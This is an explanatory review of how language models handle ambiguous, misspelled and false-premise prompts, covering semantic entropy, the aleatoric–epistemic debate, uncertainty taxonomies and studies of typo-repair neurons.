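# Uncertainty from the user's input in language models: ambiguous, noisy and mistaken prompts

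## Three kinds of faulty input, and how a model's uncertainty is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can be unsure of the right reply for two broad reasons. Model uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, when the training data left a fact out or mentioned it too rarely. Input-side uncertainty comes from the prompt, the text that the user supplies, when it is ambiguous, garbled or wrong. The two need different remedies, since a search engine can supply a missing fact but not a detail that the user left out of the question.

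### One question, spoiled three ways

The question "When did the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* open in US cinemas?" has a single answer, 16 November 2001. The table shows three faulty versions of this question, then two other questions without faults for which a model's answers can still vary widely.

| Case | Prompt | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | "When did *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* come out?" | Gives the dates of both the London premiere (4 November 2001) and the cinema release, or asks which one the user wants |
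| Noisy input | "Wehn did Hary Potter adn the Sorcerers Stone open in US cinmas?" | Gives 16 November 2001, as for the clean question |
| Flawed premise | "When did Steven Spielberg's film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* open in US cinemas?" | Points out that Chris Columbus directed it, then gives the date |
| Clear question, answer unknown to the model | "How many tickets did the Odeon Leicester Square sell for the film in its second week?" | Admits the gap, or looks the figure up |
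| Clear question, several right answers | "Name an actor who appears in the film." | Names any one of them, without hedging |

The ambiguous version is close to a real Google search that Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) used in *AmbigQA* to show how a question can seem clear until one researches the answer. An ambiguous input has more than one reasonable reading, and the difference between the readings must matter. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, count a question as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different answers. They propose that the model list each reading with its answer, up to about five, and suggest that asking the user to clarify may work better if there are more.

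A noisy input has corrupted wording but an unchanged intended meaning, so the ideal reply is the one the clean prompt would get. Sometimes, though, the meaning can't be recovered from the corrupted wording. In *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) imagine a user who asks for the travel time from New York to London by train. The user may mean London, Ontario, or may have typed "train" instead of "plane", in which case the mistake made a clear question ambiguous. Cutting a query short can also make it ambiguous. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used simple filters to flag about 124,000 of 10.4 million search queries as possibly ambiguous. They reviewed 6,336 of these and confirmed 1,511 as ambiguous from their wording alone, a category that includes fragments such as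 "what is the".

A prompt has a flawed premise when a statement it relies on is false, contradictory or missing. The Spielberg question can still be answered once the premise is corrected, because the release date does not depend on the director. If the user asks "Why did Spielberg choose to film it in England?", a good reply can only reject the premise. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, created questions with missing premises by deleting everything before the final question in school mathematics problems. Such questions can be hard to separate from ambiguous ones. In one of their examples, a dog owner has a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Like an ambiguous prompt, this one omits a detail, but its meaning is clear. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish questions that leave the user's intent unclear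 from questions whose context lacks a fact, but acknowledge that their categories overlap.

Questions with several right answers are the easiest to confuse with ambiguous ones, because both produce varied answers. Lee and colleagues propose treating a question as ambiguous if two of its valid answers cannot both hold under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this test, since Tbilisi and Atlanta belong to different Georgias. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, since Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once. "How should I organize my desk?" is also unambiguous, since many different suggestions can all be valid. This harmless variety in answers is called output variability.

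*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) makes this comparison under controlled conditions, using 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with too little context to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the versions, and human annotators checked every question. The vague versions needed the most editing because GPT-5 struggled to write questions in which no reading was more likely than the others. A model that lacks the fact should decline or look it up, whereas a model facing the vague version should ask for clarification. In the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) likewise wants its models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence.

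An older distinction in statistics separates aleatoric uncertainty, which better training could not remove because the true answers themselves vary, from epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge or training could remove. Researchers disagree about where input-side uncertainty falls in this split. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) find the split too crude and list the input as a separate source of uncertainty.

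### From tokens to a distribution over answers

At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of an exact answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Longer answers tend to score lower because they have more factors, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.71. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and concede that the practice has some empirical success but little theory behind it.

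Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so researchers usually approximate the model's distribution by sampling. They send the same prompt many times and let the model draw each token at random according to its probabilities. The answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, as with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A measure that treats these as different answers will count a confident model as unsure. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this mixing of wording with meaning as a basic difficulty in applying older uncertainty methods to language models.

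Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures a model's uncertainty in three steps. The model first generates a set of answers, ten in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each entails the other, given the question. The last step computes the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of a group. If token probabilities are available, p is the normalized sum of the probabilities of the answers in the group. If not, p is the share of samples in the group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler variant performs about as well.

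Say that ten answers to "When did *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* come out?" split into seven for 16 November 2001, two for 4 November 2001 and one for some date in 2002. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten answers with ten meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30.

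The number depends only on how the answers are split. A model that has only partly learned an obscure date could also split its answers 7/2/1, and so could a model asked ten times to name a desert animal, with seven camels, two scorpions and a fox. All three cases score 0.80, but only the film question needs a clarification, which is an addition to the prompt or a rewrite of it that selects one reading.

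The shape of the distribution may give more information than its entropy. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, questions about cars and deliveries and looked at the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. When they asked for an SUV's cargo space without saying whether the rear seats were up or down, the distribution had two peaks about half the time. A question about a fictional vehicle gave a low, flat distribution, and questions about delivery times gave roughly a bell curve. The study was exploratory, used four question templates and measured no error rate, so it is better read as an illustration than as a tested detection method.

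Grouping answers by meaning can also introduce errors. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some sampled answers said that a television service had launched in 1998 and others that it had launched on 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and so reported uncertainty where there was hardly any.

### Where a score comes from

Semantic entropy is one of several dozen uncertainty scores in use. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts them by the evidence they use: token probabilities, agreement between samples, the model's self-assessment, and its internal states.

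Scores from token probabilities, such as the geometric mean above, take little compute because they need only one answer. They require access to the probabilities, which commercial models often don't provide. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 don't provide them.

Measuring agreement between samples requires many calls to the model, but only the text of the answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes the simplest version, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer. In the film example, this share is 0.7. The full form of semantic entropy combines agreement with token probabilities, which it uses to weight the groups of answers.

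Verbalized confidence is a confidence level that the model states in words or numbers. To obtain it, an evaluator shows the model a question and its answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. Training a model on human preferences can distort its token probabilities, and according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a stated number can then be more accurate than those probabilities. However, prompting alone does not reliably correct overconfidence.

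Internal activations are the numbers that the network computes on its way to an output. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token in the text. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and its activation is one number, which may be high for some inputs and low for others. An attention head lets each token weight and combine information from other tokens in the input (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*). A layer usually has many heads, and some of them specialize.

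A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether the prompt is ambiguous, from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with activation steering, in which they add a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes.

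### Judging a score

A score is calibrated if its numbers match the observed frequencies. Among answers that carry a confidence of 80%, about 80% should be right.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, for example a wrong answer above a right one when the score measures uncertainty. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every confidence that a well-calibrated model reports leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes it poorly calibrated.

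Farquhar and colleagues used AUROC to compare scores on 30 combinations of question sets and models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all from 2023. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 at detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on strings, 0.698 for a method that shows the model its own sampled answers and reads off the probability it assigns to "True", and 0.687 for a linear probe on the final hidden state. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. The experiment tested only the detection of wrong answers and did not try to separate kinds of uncertainty. Semantic entropy also cannot catch an error that a model repeats every time. An ambiguous prompt can produce equally consistent answers if the model sticks to one reading, which is a large part of why common scores miss ambiguity.

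### AmbigQA, the standard test set

Most researchers who study ambiguous questions take examples with known readings from the dataset of Min and colleagues. The task is called AmbigQA and the dataset AmbigNQ, but later papers often use AmbigQA for both. The dataset contains 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question to fit each answer, changing as little as possible. For the question about the film, one rewrite asks about the Odeon Leicester Square and the other about cinemas.

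Over half the questions in the development and test portions had several answers. In a sample of 100, the most common cause was an unclear event (39%). For example, "get married" in a television series could mean the informal wedding or the legal one. Unclear properties (27%) and unclear names (23%) followed. Workers found many of these ambiguities only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

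The annotations are incomplete. Min and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to know when one has found every reading. Two workers who independently annotated the same question agreed only moderately, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 60.8 out of 100. In the training portion, where one worker handled each question and nobody checked the result, the share of questions with several answers drops to 47%, presumably because single workers missed some.

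There are also errors in the other direction. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, found questions labelled ambiguous that have one answer as worded. For example, the rewrites of "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" change the question by asking about 2014, 2016 and 2017. Lee and colleagues list 206 AmbigQA questions that are clear by their test but that earlier methods flag as ambiguous. One asks for the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, and its answers name a peak, a state and a country. So "over half" is a rough figure, and it depends on what counts as a reading. The gaps matter for any method scored against these labels, since a model loses points for finding a valid reading that the workers overlooked. Tang and colleagues responded by checking and repairing a small set by hand, with 96 questions from AmbigQA and four new ones.

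## Whether input-side uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic

Uncertainty from an ambiguous prompt seems to fit both categories, aleatoric and epistemic. When a user asks "When did *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* come out?", the uncertainty looks aleatoric because no amount of training can tell a model which date that user wants. It also looks epistemic because the user knows and could settle the matter in one reply. The label affects how developers respond. Those who take "aleatoric" to mean irreducible have little reason to build a system that asks, and those who take "epistemic" to mean a shortage of training data may collect more data to no effect.

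### Two formulas for the split

Two formulas are in common use, and they start from different givens. The ensemble form starts from a collection of models that all fit the training data. Each model, with parameters θ, gives its own distribution over answers, p_θ, and p̄ is the average of these distributions. Then

H(p̄) = I(y; θ) + E[H(p_θ)].

The last term, the average entropy of the individual models, is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is I(y; θ), the mutual information between the answer y and the model parameters θ. It measures how much the models disagree, or equivalently, how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which model is right.

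Suppose two models each assign probabilities to the premiere date and the cinema date. If both give each date a probability of 0.5, the average of their predictions has an entropy of 0.69 nats and so does each model's prediction, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model gives the premiere date a probability of 1 and the other gives the cinema date a probability of 1, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each model's prediction has an entropy of zero, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

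The formula can be computed without the right answer, but not without the collection of models. In theory, this collection should contain every parameter setting that is plausible given the training data, weighted by its plausibility. Nobody can compute that for a large language model, and a deployed model is only one such setting. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out, the epistemic term is then zero, and all the uncertainty is classed as aleatoric even when the model lacks the relevant fact.

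Researchers rely on substitutes, such as several separately fine-tuned copies of a model. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that disagreement between separately trained models can reflect the training procedure rather than missing knowledge. In one simulation, Young trained groups of eight small networks on a problem whose true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats. The networks' measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end.

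The reference form compares a single model with the truth. If p* is the true distribution over answers and p is the model's, then

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The total on the left is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p when the answers come from the true distribution p*. The aleatoric part is the entropy of p*, and the epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model matches p*. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to answers grouped by meaning, and *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) applies it to each token.

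Suppose that half the people who ask about the film want each date, so p* = (0.5, 0.5), while the model leans towards the cinema release with p = (0.9, 0.1). Then

H(p*) = ln 2 = 0.69 nats,

KL(p* ‖ p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats,

and the total is 1.20 nats. The ensemble form, applied to this model alone, gives a total of only 0.33 nats, the entropy of (0.9, 0.1), and calls all of it aleatoric. The two formulas therefore disagree about the size of the total as well as about how to divide it. The reference form registers the model's overconfidence, and the ensemble form does not.

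The reference form requires p*, which is rarely available. Tomov and colleagues estimated it from how often facts occur together in text. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 and an entropy of 0.63 nats. This is a reasonable estimate when a question has several right answers. But for an ambiguous question, p* has to be the share of users who mean each reading, and how often text mentions an answer may be a poor guide to that share. Tomov and colleagues also assume that the model is flexible enough to express p*, and they prove that nobody can recover the epistemic part from p alone.

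### The case for each label

The reference form supports calling this uncertainty aleatoric because, for a fixed prompt, training can reduce the divergence to zero but cannot remove the 0.69 nats of H(p*). *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point, describing ambiguity as something even a "perfect model" cannot resolve. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also classifies underspecified instructions as aleatoric uncertainty, and then recommends asking the user to clarify.

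*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) uses an ensemble of clarifications instead of an ensemble of models, and calls the resulting disagreement aleatoric. It also proposes reducing this uncertainty by asking the user. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues object that the proposal makes no sense if aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible by definition. They would define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment can reduce, and they count a clarifying question as an experiment. Under this definition, ambiguity becomes "epistemic intention uncertainty".

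*Why Don't You Know?* likewise treats ambiguity as reducible through clarification. Tomov and colleagues leave underspecified questions out of their study of aleatoric uncertainty for this reason, but they keep questions with several right answers and use "ambiguity" to describe those. Results on "aleatoric uncertainty" in these papers may therefore cover different kinds of question.

### Definitions that contradict each other

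Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the problem extends well beyond ambiguous prompts, because published definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty conflict even in toy examples. In one, a model estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and after training it considers only 0 and 1 possible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, since the two candidates predict opposite outcomes, but close to zero if it is defined by the number of models still plausible, since the data have ruled out every value in between. A third definition uses the distance between the input and the training data, so it gives no answer unless that distance is known.

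The term "aleatoric" has the same problem. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave some error however much data is collected. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can do better, and others call it epistemic because a curve could. Tomov and colleagues avoid the dispute by assuming that the model can represent the true relationship.

Kirchhof and colleagues add that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are barely distinguishable in practice. They cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two terms of the ensemble formula had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, for example in an ensemble trained to classify photographs. This is good evidence against the estimators but weaker evidence against the concepts, since poor approximations could also produce such correlations. Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate this objection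 and reply, citing *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), that even the prediction interval of a simple linear model does not divide into an aleatoric part and an estimation part that add up to the whole interval.

Kirchhof and colleagues' argument about chatbots applies most directly to faulty prompts. At any fixed point in a conversation, the text so far leaves some uncertainty about the answer that no model could remove, so one can call it aleatoric. But the chatbot can reduce that uncertainty by asking a follow-up question or searching for a document, which would make it epistemic. To resolve this, they adopt a view from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote about engineering models in 2009. The uncertainty counts as epistemic until the chatbot decides to stop asking, and as aleatoric from then on, unless it thinks of another question. The label then depends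 on which uncertainties someone intends to reduce, and two people can reasonably choose differently.

Instead of arguing over the label, Kirchhof and colleagues want researchers to study underspecification, of which they describe two forms. In task underspecification, the model does not know what the user wants done. If x is the prompt, t a possible task and y the next token, the model's distribution is a mixture over tasks:

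P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt.

For example, a user might paste in an email without comment. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the user wanting a summary and 0.4 to the user wanting a reply, its output distribution mixes the two in those proportions, even if it could do either task perfectly. In context underspecification, the task is clear but some information is missing. Kirchhof and colleagues also use the release date of the first *Harry Potter* film as their example of this. They stress that neither form can be "trained away", because the gap arises when the user writes the prompt.

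Asking the user a question does not always work either. Users can usually say which task they have in mind, but they may not know the missing fact. The dog owner who asks about a dose, for example, may have to weigh the dog before answering.

Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the old terms, which they still consider useful in training and in choosing what data to collect. Their companion post for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, advises writers to define the terms each time and to speak of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties in the plural. It also suggests starting from the practical task, since the best method for flagging wrong answers may not be the best for deciding when to abstain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) is more radical and proposes replacing the split with measures based on a particular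 decision and the losses it could lead to. For the film question, these losses might be the annoyance of an unnecessary question and the harm of a wrong date.

### What one holds fixed

Most contradictions about ambiguity disappear once a writer says what may change and what stays fixed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues favor the epistemic label, but they use a coin toss to explain why the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is only unambiguous within a given model of the situation. The toss is random to an onlooker, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* makes the same argument with a die and a formula. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y | x), the variance of the outcome Y given the recorded inputs x, so recording more inputs may reduce it. For a language model, x is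 the prompt, so a clarification changes x and may reduce the variance in the same way.

Young's proof shows that the standard formula for epistemic uncertainty can contradict a common textbook definition, which is the uncertainty that more data would remove, when the definition doesn't specify where the data come from. Suppose a hidden coin has already landed. All the training data come from a region where the labels are unrelated to the coin, and the model must predict a label in another region, where the label always matches the coin. More training data never help, so the mutual information stays at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Under the formula, all of this uncertainty is epistemic, even though more training data would not remove it. A single observation from the other region would remove it completely.

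Young concludes that whether an uncertainty can be reduced depends on both the uncertainty and how data is collected. Epistemic uncertainty therefore has one part that more of the same data would remove and another that only a different source of data would remove. That source can be noisy. If labels in the second region match the coin only 90% of the time, the epistemic term starts at 0.37 nats and, by Young's bound, falls below 0.08 nats after five observations.

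Ambiguous prompts, which Young does not discuss, fit the second part well. More web text can teach a model what most people mean by a question, but to learn what this user means, the model needs an observation from elsewhere, namely the user's reply. In a chat, where the model can ask for that reply, ambiguity is epistemic in this sense, but it is in effect aleatoric for a program that sorts archived queries overnight with nobody to ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a similar case with software tools, where noise in a tool's output is aleatoric when the agent receives it, but the agent can sometimes reduce it by repeating the query.

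This defence keeps the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" usable, but it makes them depend on the application. The term "input-side uncertainty" is useful because it identifies only where the uncertainty comes from and leaves open who could remove it.

### Where typos and false premises fall

The debate is almost entirely about ambiguity. A typo differs because it adds uncertainty about the intended message, and knowledge of the language can remove part of that uncertainty. Take the question "What is the capital of Austrlia?" Adding one letter gives Australia and deleting one gives Austria, so the answer is either Canberra or Vienna. Suppose 95% of people who type this mean Australia, but a model with a weak grasp of spelling mistakes assigns probability 0.6 to Canberra and 0.4 to Vienna. In the reference form, H(p*) is 0.20 nats and the divergence is 0.33. A model that knew more about how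 people mistype could remove the 0.33, but the 0.20 would remain until the user confirmed the country.

The proportions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty vary from typo to typo. The misspelled version of the film question leaves almost no doubt about what the user meant, so nearly all the uncertainty it causes is epistemic. Typing "train" instead of "plane" produces a correctly spelled question, so knowledge of spelling doesn't help a model detect the mistake.

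The analysis so far takes the typed text as given. If we instead define p* by what each user intended, each user's prompt has a single right answer and H(p*) is zero. The average total uncertainty for "Austrlia" is still 0.53 nats, but all of it now counts as epistemic.

The question "Why did Spielberg choose to film it in England?" has a false premise. The true distribution puts all its weight on a correction, so the aleatoric part is zero. The epistemic part is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correction. If p is 0.05, the epistemic part is 3.0 nats, far more than in any of the examples above.

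However, none of this may show up in a measurement, because the people computing the score don't have p*. If the model gives one invented reason the other 95% of the time, the entropy of its answers is only 0.20 nats, and if it never makes the correction, the entropy is zero. An ensemble helps only if some of its members reject the premise. If they all accept it and invent the same reason, both terms of the ensemble formula are also zero. A false premise can therefore cause a serious error without adding any measured uncertainty, and the aleatoric and epistemic labels are then of little use for detecting it.

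### Sorting uncertainty by source

Several groups now sort uncertainty by where it arises. *Why Don't You Know?* distinguishes input, model and output uncertainty, partly because each calls for a different action. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, divide it into input, knowledge and decoding (the procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities). Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, keep aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and add two more types. "Surface form uncertainty" comes from rare words, complex syntax or unusual phrasing, and "operational uncertainty" comes from mistakes the model makes while generating its answer, such as arithmetic errors. Ou and colleagues follow the computation from the prompt and the parameters to the token probabilities and then to the decoded text.

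| Taxonomy | Sources of uncertainty | What a developer or system would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Don't You Know?* | Input ambiguity, model knowledge, output variability | Ask the user; decline or look the fact up; give any valid answer |
| Taparia and colleagues | Input ambiguity, knowledge gaps, decoding randomness | Ask the user; look the fact up or add training data; change the sampling settings |
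| Guo and colleagues | Surface form, aleatoric (ambiguity), epistemic, operational | Choose the model or uncertainty score that suits the task |
| Ou and colleagues | Input, parameters, token probabilities, decoding | Choose a measuring method aimed at the suspected source |

The lists look alike but would sometimes lead to different behavior. Suppose a user asks for the name of an actor in the film, and ten samples give six different actors. Under the scheme in *Why Don't You Know?*, this is output variability, and the system should name one. Taparia and colleagues have no such category, so their method would probably attribute the variety to decoding randomness and suggest different sampling settings, although nothing is wrong with the answers.

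Taparia and colleagues measure each source of uncertainty by varying it while holding the others fixed and computing semantic entropy each time. For the input, they had GPT-5-nano paraphrase each question five times. For knowledge, they fine-tuned five copies of the model with different random seeds, and for decoding, they sampled five answers to the same prompt. They then tested how well each score predicted wrong answers from two older open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B.

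On trivia questions, the input score reached an AUROC of 0.705 for Llama and 0.761 for Gemma, and the decoding score reached 0.731 for Llama and 0.636 for Gemma. The knowledge score was at chance for both models (0.499 and 0.498), which is consistent with Young's argument that disagreement between copies is a poor indicator of missing knowledge. On school mathematics problems, no score did well, and the input score for Gemma fell to 0.334, so high uncertainty tended to go with correct answers.

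The input score also probably measures sensitivity to wording rather than ambiguity. The paraphrases are supposed to preserve the question's meaning, so they should preserve its ambiguity too. A model that always takes "come out" to mean the cinema release could give the same date for all five versions and score zero. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that their sources of uncertainty interact and that the three scores do not add up to a total.

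Guo and colleagues have the model paraphrase each question, clarify it, answer it and check the answer. Their ambiguity score is the change in meaning between the paraphrase and the clarified version, and their epistemic score is the entropy of the checked answers. They tested how well each score predicted which questions a model would get wrong more than 30% of the time, using four small models from 2024, three sets of questions and 32 responses per question. The epistemic score had AUROCs from 0.868 to 0.955, and the ambiguity score had AUROCs from 0.448 to 0.526.

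Guo and colleagues think the ambiguity score did poorly because most of the questions were short and clear. If so, the test is weak evidence of how the score would perform on ambiguous ones. Their surface form score has a more basic problem. It measures how many words change between a question and its paraphrases, but a question can be easy to reword without being hard to understand.

Ou and colleagues' work is more useful for choosing a method than for deciding how a system should reply. They list which sources of uncertainty each of several dozen methods can measure. On their list, semantic entropy covers token probabilities and decoding but not the input. An ambiguous prompt can still raise the score, but only indirectly, through those later stages. They also compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming problems, but they did not choose any of these problems for having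 faulty prompts, so their ranking doesn't show which method handles such prompts best.

Typos and false premises have no settled place in these schemes. Ou and colleagues put perturbed wording under input uncertainty, together with ambiguity and incompleteness. This grouping would hide the difference between prompts the model should repair and prompts it should ask the user about. Guo and colleagues' surface form category fits typos more closely, whereas Taparia and colleagues explicitly exclude corrupted text from their paraphrases. Yang and colleagues list users' input errors among the sources of uncertainty that arise once a model is in use. None of the four taxonomies in the table has a category for false premises, for which the right action would be to correct the user.

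## Typos and other noise: repair inside the model and effects on confidence

A reader who sees a misspelled word weighs its letters against what the writer probably meant. The noisy-channel rule, which applies Bayes' rule to garbled messages, expresses this as a calculation. Because the rule describes an ideal reader, it provides a standard for judging how a language model handles typos.

### What an ideal reader would conclude

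The rule is

P(intended | typed) ∝ P(typed | intended) × P(intended).

The first factor on the right, the channel, is the chance that someone who meant a particular word would type these letters. The second, the prior, is the chance that they meant that word, given the rest of the sentence. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) applies the rule to conversation and lets both factors vary by speaker, since some people make more slips than others and people talk about different things.

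Suppose a user types "crbs". Leaving the "a" out of either "crabs" or "carbs" produces this string, so the channel probability is about equal for both words, and the final probabilities depend on the prior. In "How long should I boil live crbs?", hardly anyone would mean carbs. If the priors are 0.999 for crabs and 0.001 for carbs, those are also the final probabilities, and the model should answer. In "Can my dog eat crbs?", both words make sense. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the uncertainty is 0.67 nats. Only the user can remove this uncertainty, as with "Austrlia", so the model should cover both readings or ask.

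The channel matters more when the typo is itself a word, as in "How long should I boil live carbs?" If people who mean carbs type it correctly 98% of the time, people who mean crabs type "carbs" 0.2% of the time, and the rest of the sentence makes crabs 10,000 times as likely as carbs, then the odds in favor of crabs are 10,000 × 0.002 / 0.98, or about 20 to 1. In "Can my dog eat carbs?", the rest of the sentence favors crabs by only 1.5 to 1, so the odds are over 300 to 1 in favor of carbs.

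Language models are well suited to estimating the prior because they learn to predict which words occur together. The channel is harder to estimate because nobody can observe the sentence a writer intended. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) applies the rule to sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine but make no sense on reflection. It takes the prior from a language model and bases the channel on the number of edits between the faulty sentence and plausible corrections. The combined probabilities helped explain how strong the illusion was.

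### How a typo changes the tokens

A language model receives tokens rather than letters, and a single wrong letter can change the tokens completely. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) examines models in which "young" is one token but the misspelling "youneg" is two, "you" and "neg". Neither is related to youth, so the model has to reconstruct the word from these pieces and the surrounding text.

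To find the parts of a model that repair typos, Tsuji and colleagues tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on dictionary definitions. The models had to name the word defined, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they kept the definitions for which it gave the right word with the highest probability, so accuracy on clean text was 100%. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words, so "a young swan" could become "a youneg s5wan".

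A neuron might respond to "youneg" only because the word now takes up two tokens. As a control, the researchers also cut the correctly spelled word into two tokens, "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron by

Δ = activation on typos − the larger of (activation on clean text, activation on re-split text),

averaging each activation over many definitions. A neuron with average activations of 0.9 on typos, 0.2 on clean text and 0.6 on re-split text would score 0.3. The top 0.5% of neurons by this score are what they call typo neurons.

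Gemma 2 has many of these neurons in its early layers, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have many in their late layers, and all three families have many in their middle layers. Earlier research had linked the early and late layers to converting between tokens and words, and the middle layers to using the wider context. Tsuji and colleagues therefore conclude that models repair typos using both neighboring tokens and the sentence as a whole. This is plausible, but they infer it from where the neurons are rather than from a direct test of what they do.

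### Why typo neurons are not specific to typos

The researchers then switched off the typo neurons in the Gemma 2 models and, for comparison, an equal number of random neurons. The table shows the share of words each model still identified when the definitions were clean or had one typo.

| Model | Definitions | Intact model | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Clean | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
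| Gemma 2 2B | One typo | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Clean | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | One typo | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Clean | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 27B | One typo | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Removing the typo neurons from the smallest model lowered accuracy on definitions with a typo from 0.86 to 0.73, but it lowered accuracy on clean definitions even more, from 1.00 to 0.84. Removing random neurons did no harm. The drop on definitions with a typo is weak evidence of a repair mechanism, because removing neurons that only repaired typos would not have affected clean text. A typo lowered accuracy by 14 points in the intact model and by 11 in the altered one, so removing these neurons did not make typos more harmful. In the two larger models, the drop caused by a typo shrank from 7 points to 3 in one and stayed at 5 in the other.

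This result is less surprising given the scoring method, which measures how much more active a neuron is on typos. A neuron that is highly active on all text and slightly more so on typos can therefore rank near the top. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons also process general grammar and word structure. They acknowledge that their method cannot separate neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt. They also compared definitions that the models got right despite a typo with those they got wrong, and found more typo neurons in the early middle layers for the right ones. This correlation makes those layers the best candidates for repair, but does not prove that repair happens there.

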